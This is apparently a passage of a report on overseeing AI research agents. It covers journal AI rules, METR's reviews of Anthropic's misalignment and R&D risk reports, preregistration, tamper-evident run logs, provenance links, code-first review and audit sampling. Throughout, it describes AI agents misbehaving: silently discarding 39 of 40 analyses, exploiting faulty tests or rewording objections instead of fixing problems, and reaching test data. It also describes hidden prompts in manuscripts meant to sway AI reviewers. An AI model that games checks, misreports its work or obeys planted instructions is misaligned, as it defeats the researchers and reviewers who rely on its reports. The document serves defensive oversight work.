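The hospital group could use an arrangement like this for the kidney study. An outside checker would work on the hospital's computers and certify that the script gives p = 0.03 on the real records. Surgisphere refused its reviewers this kind of access. The certificate would rule out a copying error or an invented number. However, the checker would not catch the mix-up of creatinine units without also reading the code, or learn of the 39 discarded runs unless the hospital group handed over the run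 log.

### What journals and conferences required in 2026

Most venues' rules on AI concern responsibility and disclosure. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues summarise the common requirements in *greCAPTCHA* (2026), though the details differ between venues.

| Subject | Common rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | AI cannot be an author, and human authors answer for everything in the paper | *Science*, ICML, ICLR |
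| Disclosure and checking | Authors must disclose substantial AI use and check generated claims, references, code and analyses | NeurIPS, *BMJ*, *JAMA* |
| Research evidence | AI may not fabricate or materially alter primary data, images or results | *Nature*, Elsevier, Sage |
| Reviewing | Referees may not hand their judgment to AI or upload papers to unapproved systems | ICML, CVPR, PLOS |

The summary includes no general requirement to submit an agent's run log. An author could therefore disclose that an agent did the kidney analysis and confirm having checked it without telling the referee about the other 39 runs. A false disclosure or confirmation may have consequences if somebody discovers it, but the rules give the referee little information that would help. Payan and colleagues point out that editors often have to investigate suspected violations without direct access to the research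 process.

The machine-learning journal TMLR asks for even less. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow AI models as "general-purpose assistive tools" and make authors fully responsible for the content. They have no separate rule on disclosing AI use, and they encourage but do not require authors to submit code.

Some venues have added penalties or screening, mostly aimed at careless writing. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a penalty that the preprint server arXiv announced in May. If a paper contains clear evidence that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references, all its authors face a one-year ban. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on its position papers, which rated 273 of 971 as entirely AI-written. But changing one of the detector's settings reduced the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. Even a perfect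 detector would not help with the kidney study, where the researcher could write every sentence by hand and still report only one of 40 runs.

### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, picked ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to a call, according to 机器之心's summary of his post on the journal's blog. One team withdrew its paper, one author was too busy and another did not turn up. The calls for the other seven papers went ahead.

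Only one paper's authors answered all his questions. Three other papers had authors who could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The last three papers each had a single author, who could not answer basic questions, such as where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. Two of these three authors later sent written answers, which a detector rated as entirely AI-generated.

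While explaining how the analysis worked, one author unwittingly revealed that they had tried different analyses until the result became significant. The paper-only reviews discussed earlier could not reliably uncover this, but a conversation can if the author knows what happened and does not realise that it is a problem.

Authors who understood their paper could still be wrong. Shah found a major error in a main conclusion of the one paper whose authors had answered every question, and they acknowledged it. The journal rejected all ten papers but let its authors correct and resubmit this one. Because Shah selected papers that were already heading for rejection, the results do not show how many TMLR authors understand their work. The exercise took him 20 to 25 hours, and the journal's submissions had tripled in a year.

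Shah and his colleagues have since built greCAPTCHA, a supervised exam with AI-generated questions about the author's paper. Payan and colleagues tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. The test is not accurate enough to reject papers automatically. At best, it misclassified about one case in five, according to 机器之心, and some participants complained that the grading was too rigid.

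Payan and colleagues acknowledge that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence, and that the exam does not show whether the work is reproducible. The exam can also miss what an unsupervised agent did. The kidney researcher might explain logistic regression perfectly and defend the seven-day window without knowing that the agent had tried a 30-day one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A company that will not publish its evidence can still show it to an outside reviewer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from the company's models is unlikely. The public version has redactions. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of one of the assessments.

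In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. The section concerns misalignment, meaning AI models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Much like a referee with a longer manuscript, the reviewers could read passages that the public could not, but had no access to the underlying records.

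Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

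The second case, in November, involved much more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

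METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. One benchmark index showed a speedup of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the 1.9 to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

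Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Under its agreement with the company, it could also disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on this point. In the public version, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster,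 "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but sounded more certain. The public could know this only because an outside reviewer had read both versions.

### What a reader can infer from hidden evidence

A reader of the November assessment can conclude that a skilled outside team saw important internal evidence and still thought a doubling likely, but cannot check the estimate or try another reasonable analysis of the redacted data. That matters because METR's own alternatives ranged so widely and, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

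The statement about redactions is itself useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from its earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader could therefore assume that the published evidence was nearly complete. In November, readers knew that important evidence was missing, but not whether each piece supported or weakened the conclusions. Without such statements, the two reports might have looked equally well supported.

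Readers also need to know whether the company could have stopped publication. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. But suppose a company commissions ten reviews, half of them favourable, and blocks four of the five critical ones. The public then sees five favourable reviews and one critical one. A veto therefore makes published praise less convincing, but it is no reason to discount published criticism.

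Critics also question whether METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Gyges wrote before the October and November reviews, in which METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on several points. Those disagreements show that METR did not simply repeat the company's view, though a more distant auditor might still have been harsher.

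The same approach would suit the kidney study, where the patients' records are confidential but the number of analyses is not. An auditor with access to the full run log could report that the agent had tried 40 specifications and published one, without revealing anything about a patient.

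## Ways to oversee an AI research assistant, and the evidence for each

An auditor can count the kidney agent's 40 specifications only if someone kept the log, and by the time of the audit the agent has already chosen one. Some safeguards therefore restrict the agent while it works, and others help the person who checks the result. Each misses some faults, so the hospital group would need several.

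### Fixing the analysis before the results are visible

An agent that has to fix its analysis before it sees any outcomes cannot pick the one with the smallest p-value. The usual objection is that this stops the agent from exploring, which is much of what makes it useful. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, describe a rule that allows some exploration. They call it Lock Before Reveal, and it works on participants in batches:

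1. The agent fixes its analysis of the first batch.
2. The system reveals that batch's outcomes and permanently records the result.
3. The agent studies everything revealed so far and may change its analysis, but only for later batches.
4. After the last batch, the system averages the recorded results over all participants.

Every outcome counts as evidence and also guides the search, but it never counts as evidence for an analysis that it helped to choose.

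To test the rule, the researchers took real databases, including Formula 1 results and beer ratings, and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment that had no effect. Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. The models had ten rounds to revise each analysis, during which they saw the estimate and p-value, and then reported whether the effect was significant.

| How the model worked | False positives, by model | All models together |
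|---|---|---|
| Searched on the complete data | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Fixed each batch's analysis before seeing its outcomes | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| Kept its first analysis, with no search | Not given | 7.5% |

The models that never searched also had false-positive rates above 5%, so searching probably does not explain the small excess in the second row. The order of events made the difference, since false positives rose to 8.8–12.1% when the researchers took the analyses that models had written under the rule, ran them all on the complete data and kept the most significant one.

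Exploration was still worthwhile. In experiments with a real effect, the full version of the agent produced confidence intervals 13–17% narrower than those from an analysis with no adjustment. The traditional safe method, which reserves some of the data for exploration, made them 2–7% wider.

The rule does not directly apply to the kidney study. The models could choose only which background variables to adjust for, while the kidney agent also chose the patients, the time window and the definition of injury. If the agent changed any of these between batches, the final average would mix answers to different questions. The proof also requires treatment to be assigned at random, and in this study doctors decided who got the drug.

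The hospital group could instead use the traditional method, in which the agent would explore 20,000 patients' records, fix one analysis, and run it once on the other 40,000. This would prevent the agent's choice among analyses from distorting the p-value, but it would not remove the bias that arises if doctors give the drug to sicker patients. The hospital group would have to withhold the second set of outcomes itself until the analysis was fixed, because a plan is weak evidence that the analysis was chosen in advance if the agent already had the data.

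A fixed plan does not protect against lucky results either. In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with AI agents on 12 studies of language-model design and registered predictions for 11 of them. They predicted that one change would lower a model's prediction error by more than 2 units. The registered test confirmed this with a reduction of 4.0, but the average reduction over three random seeds was only 1.4, which is within the noise.

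### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

An ordinary analysis plan offers little protection when a language model labels the data, for example by looking for signs of kidney injury in doctors' notes. The model is already available, so the researcher could try 20 prompts and then file a plan containing the one that gave the most convenient results.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to prevent p-hacking with LLMs. The researcher uses current models to choose the prompt and the test, then preregisters them, along with precise rules about which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researcher runs the preregistered analysis on it. Nobody could have tuned the prompt to that model, because the prompt was fixed before the model's release.

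The team tested the idea with 11 set-ups, 20 models from four companies, and two tasks with no real effect to find. In one task, the model had to identify AI-written reviews among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it had to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The team counted a set-up as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

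Most hacks failed on the next model, including 17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team also followed its own protocol, filing a plan on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of seven hacks failed on it. In a simulation with real effects, the next model detected those effects about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did.

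These figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the threshold for a hack was low. A model guessing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such hacks would fail to repeat by chance alone. That is close to the 73% the team observed. Only two diary results reached 59%, the level that would be significant with 100 answers. The experiment therefore shows that chance results tend to disappear with a new model, but it provides less evidence about prompts that push every model in the same direction.

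A dishonest researcher could also file many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that some registries block near-duplicate plans or eventually make every plan public. The median wait for the next model is about ten days, although a hospital might need much longer to approve a new model for use on patient records.

### A run log that the agent cannot edit

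A complete log would reveal the 39 discarded kidney analyses, provided the agent does not write it. In K-Dense BYOK, a free research assistant that runs on the scientist's own computer, the application records the agent's actions. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), who built it, explain in *K-Dense BYOK* that each action adds one line containing the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files read or written. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. But the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and an agent that can run commands might still be able to change it, so a hospital should also send a copy to a separate machine.

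Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank the protection of a log on four levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| None | Anybody with access can change entries unnoticed |
| Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| Hash-chained | Each entry contains a code computed from the one before, so a changed entry no longer fits the next |
| Signed | Outsiders can verify the log without trusting the system that produced it |

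Checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record take little computing time. In tests, they added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

The log also has to contain the right information. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the log, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however much else the log contains. If the kidney log omits when the agent first opened the outcome data, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent chose the seven-day window before opening the data. Existing logs often leave out retries and fallbacks. The model's name can also be unreliable, because a provider may change the model behind it. The auditing tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) therefore records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports.

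The most useful line for a reviewer would be a count, such as "40 specifications run, one reported, 39 discarded". The count is reliable only if the system opens each run's record before the run starts. Tian and colleagues did this for their 12 studies and published 482 run records covering 36 days, including 31 for runs that failed or were stopped. Their agents could repeat a run after an equipment failure, but not because the result looked wrong.

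Failed runs should be included in the count because a disappointing result can easily be labeled a "technical failure." *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, similarly keeps the full record of every failed trial so that an agent's score doesn't improve just because its hardest trials crashed.

OpenSAFELY, a health-research platform that lets researchers analyse English GP records without seeing them, already publishes a list of runs. Its *Event log* lists every request, with the project, the researcher, the time and whether it succeeded. In one entry from September 2025, a University of Bristol request failed with one of its 904 jobs complete. The log shows how often a team ran its code, but a reader has to look at the code to find out how many specifications the team tried, because one job may contain 40 regressions or none.

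Ding and colleagues point out that a count also misses anything done outside the logging system. A researcher could explore the data on a laptop, then ask the logged agent to run only the winning specification.

### Logs that are too long, too private or too expensive

Few reviewers will read a log from beginning to end, but they can check the count first to see whether a search took place. For more specific questions, they can use a second agent. In *DiscoveryAgent*, the research system saves its state at every step, and an audit agent answers questions about the saved record, such as which run produced a claim. Scientists who used the audit agent found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand, although the developers were testing their own system.

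The developers also used it when audit agents discovered that a research agent had gained access to test data while building a model. They located the round in which this happened, restored an earlier state, blocked the access and reran the affected work. With only the final paper, they would have had a suspiciously good score and no way to tell which later results the leak had contaminated.

Privacy is a harder objection, because a log can contain patients' data. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* gives the example of a user who accidentally prints a few patients' rows while fixing a bug. The platform shows users only the last 10 kilobytes of each log. For an outside auditor, the hospital could hide the contents of an entry but leave the entry in place, so the auditor would still count 40 runs. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) mentions this approach among recent proposals.

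Small groups can afford to keep the basic records. The project in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* kept the detailed records described earlier, using hosted language models and one laptop for all its local computing. K-Dense BYOK is free, and so is the code that Tian and colleagues used to manage their studies. The larger burden is the time people spend checking the records.

### Linking every number to the run that produced it

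Misattribution is much easier to catch when each reported number links to the run that produced it. Without such links, the claim-to-evidence checker described earlier can only infer the source from nearby words.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a standard for such links, called PROV. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains its three basic classes:

| Class | Meaning | In the kidney study |
|---|---|---|
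| Entity | A piece of data | The cleaned patient table; the result file containing 0.03 |
| Activity | A process that uses or produces data | Run 17, which used the table and produced the file |
| Agent | The person or software responsible | The AI agent; the researcher who instructed it |

Suppose the report gives p = 0.03 for a 30-day window and links that number to run 17. A reviewer can follow the link and see that the run covered seven days. If a number has no link, the author has to explain where it came from.

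The basic links don't show why the agent started run 18. *PROV-AGENT* extends the standard to the agent's prompts, responses and decisions. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that, whenever a model's output determines the next step, the record should include the model's version, its exact input, the decision rule and the resulting action. With these details, a reviewer could see that the kidney agent dropped the 30-day window just after getting p = 0.09. Ding and colleagues caution that an agent may not have acted on the reason it logs, so the sequence of actions is better evidence than the explanation.

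Links also go out of date. If the agent corrects the creatinine units and redraws the plot, the text may still describe the old one. K-Dense BYOK stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change, and flags a notebook entry if the file it cites has a newer version. It also labels each link by the evidence for it: "observed" if the application detected it directly, "inferred" if another step could have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the model's own output. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that the application doesn't fingerprint files above 512 megabytes and that its log does not yet capture the software environment.

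The missing software environment makes the work harder to rerun. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code and results) whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 gave the original result. Missing or unusable software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

Even a perfect link only identifies where a number came from, not whether it is right.

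### Automated checks, another company's model, then a person

Simple programs should check an analysis first, because they take little compute and always give the same answer. They can confirm that totals add up, that every number has a link, and that the runs match the plan. Tian and colleagues' checker, for instance, compares each run's record with the approved design and lists every difference the design does not allow, without relying on the agent's account of what it did.

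A model auditor can then look for problems that take some understanding to spot, such as a result in the wrong units. Using another company's model is a sensible precaution, although the tests described earlier could not separate leniency towards a model's own work from ordinary differences in strictness. Those tests also produced enough false alarms that a person should check each serious objection before anybody accuses the author.

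People can also take the decisions that shape the research. In Tian and colleagues' studies, agents wrote the code, reviewed each other's changes and ran experiments, but had to stop for a person's approval at four points:

- starting new work or changing what a study compares;
- accepting a change to the code, unless a person had delegated the decision;
- exceeding the computing budget;
- concluding a study.

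At each stop, the agent presented its evidence, up to three options, and a recommendation. This keeps the number of decisions manageable, but people may approve recommendations too readily. The study had no comparison group without the stops, so it shows that the arrangement is workable but not how many errors it prevented.

Agents may also learn to pass a check without doing sound work. Sakana's kernels, for example, passed by exploiting a faulty test. An auditor can invite this by sending every objection back to the agent and letting it revise until the objections stop, because the agent may reword the sentence that revealed a problem instead of fixing the problem. It is safer to run the checks where the agent cannot edit them, take the list of expected runs from the original plan, and save some checks until the report is final. The benchmark in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* also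 keeps raw records of the agent's commands, so a person can check whether the agent searched for the answers. These precautions are reasonable, but the evidence for them is mostly past failures, and a more capable agent may find new ways around the precautions.

### Code-first review

Journals could change what they ask reviewers to read. In June 2026, Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposed that authors submit code, data, settings and a short list of claims instead of a finished paper. An AI system under the journal's control would then do most of the preparation:

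1. check that the submission is complete;
2. rebuild the software environment, recording any repairs;
3. inspect the code for faults such as results typed in by hand;
4. run the experiments;
5. extract the results;
6. match each claim to its evidence;
7. write a cautious summary for reviewers.

In the eighth and last stage, human reviewers judge the work and authors reply. Authors can change the summary only by changing the code or the claims, or by winning an appeal.

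Chen illustrates this with an invented paper on network scheduling. The claim that the method reduces delays is supported, but only for synthetic data. The claim about throughput is partly supported, because one comparison method failed during the test. The system labels a third claim, that the method works on real 5G networks, as unsupported because the authors submitted no such experiment. In an ordinary paper, a tired referee might have accepted that claim because it was written confidently.

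The proposal addresses fabrication, coding errors and overstated conclusions. It would do less to reveal discarded runs like those in the kidney study, because the author chooses which claims and scripts to submit. A folder with one claim and one script would look complete even if other runs had been discarded, so a journal would also have to require the run log.

Chen has not built the system and argues for it using reasoning and other people's results. One of Chen's reasons for caution, that the best agents scored about 21% on benchmarks for reproducing research, is already dated, because Claude Code later completed 93.4% of the social science tasks described earlier. It is still unclear how well agents would handle a journal's submissions, which are less tidy than those tasks.

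Chen also expects some authors to attack the system. Code could behave differently when it detects a review, or a file could contain hidden instructions telling the AI to give a favourable review. Chen cites a report of 18 manuscripts with such hidden prompts. Chen's suggested defences include isolated machines, randomised tests, and treating all submitted text as untrustworthy. For confidential data, the journal could send the code to a secure centre. For experiments too expensive to repeat in full, Chen suggests a smaller test and a full rerun of a sample.

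### Rerunning a random sample

A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. Suppose a share f of a report's claims is bad. A claim picked at random is sound with probability 1 − f. If the reviewer picks n claims independently, all of them are sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad claim is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the claims are bad, a reviewer who checks n claims at random has a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding no bad ones. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, 0.9ⁿ must be no more than 0.1. This requires n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9, so 22 checks are enough.

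| Share of claims that are bad | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 50% | 4 |

The number of checks needed depends little on the report's length if the share of bad claims stays the same. A short report needs slightly fewer because the reviewer won't pick the same claim twice. If four of a report's 40 claims are bad, checking 17 at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them.

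The formula assumes that checking a bad claim always reveals the error. If it does so only 70% of the time, the reviewer needs 32 checks instead of 22. A reviewer who only reruns the agent's script will never detect some errors, such as the mix-up of creatinine units.

A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If 5% of the claims are bad, a reviewer who checks 22 of them will still find no errors about a third of the time. The reviewer should always check the most important result and sample from the rest at random. The reviewer should choose the sample after the report is final, because an agent that knows which claims will be checked could take care only with those.

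### A 16-hour audit of the kidney study

Suppose the hospital group lets an outside auditor spend 16 hours on the kidney study, and the report contains 60 numbers. The auditor could divide the time as shown below, though the hours are rough guesses.

| Step | Hours | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the run log and count the runs | 1 | The 39 discarded runs, and whether the agent chose the seven-day window after seeing results |
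| Rerun all 40 saved specifications | 1 | How much the result depends on the choice of specification |
| Trace all 60 numbers automatically and examine the mismatches | 1.5 | A seven-day result reported as a 30-day one |
| Have another company's model read the code, then check its objections | 2 | Differences between the code and the methods paragraph |
| Rebuild the main result from the raw records with new code | 5 | The mix-up of units, and the effect of dropping 11,788 records |
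| Recheck 22 randomly chosen numbers, at 15 minutes each | 5.5 | A widespread problem in the rest of the report |

A reviewer can rebuild at most one result in five hours. The teams that reran the analyses in economics and political science papers spent an average of 13 working days on each paper.

The auditor can do all this without taking any patient's record out of the hospital. OpenSAFELY is one model for organising this. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), which runs the platform, researchers write their code on randomly generated dummy data, and the system then runs it on the real records. At least two trained people check each table or plot before it leaves the secure environment. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, add that the platform keeps an audit trail of all code run on the real data. Because researchers write the code without seeing patients' records,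 OpenSAFELY can publish it without revealing anything about the patients.

The Bennett Institute argues that working on dummy data also discourages researchers from changing the analysis halfway through. They can still look at their results and submit new code, but each new request appears in the public list.

Dummy data could hide a unit mix-up in the kidney study. If the hospital cannot send patient records to an AI company, the outside model would have to work from the code and invented patients. The invented creatinine values would probably all be in the same unit, so the model would have no evidence of a mix-up. A model on the hospital's own computers could examine the real values, but Brueckner and colleagues warn that small local models often struggle with tasks that take many steps. The auditor should therefore personally compare the creatinine values from each hospital while rebuilding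 the main result. A mix-up would be easy to see because one hospital's values would be 88 times as high.

An auditor with only four hours should start with the run log and spend the remaining time on the main result. Random checks would cover 16 numbers in that time, and the auditor could find all of them correct without noticing the 39 discarded runs.

If the hospital kept no log, the auditor could not count the runs. If the original model and prompt are available, replaying the agent on the hospital's computers might still show how strongly its choice depended on the results. Otherwise, the auditor could confirm that the calculation is correct but would have to report that nobody knows how many other calculations the agent tried.
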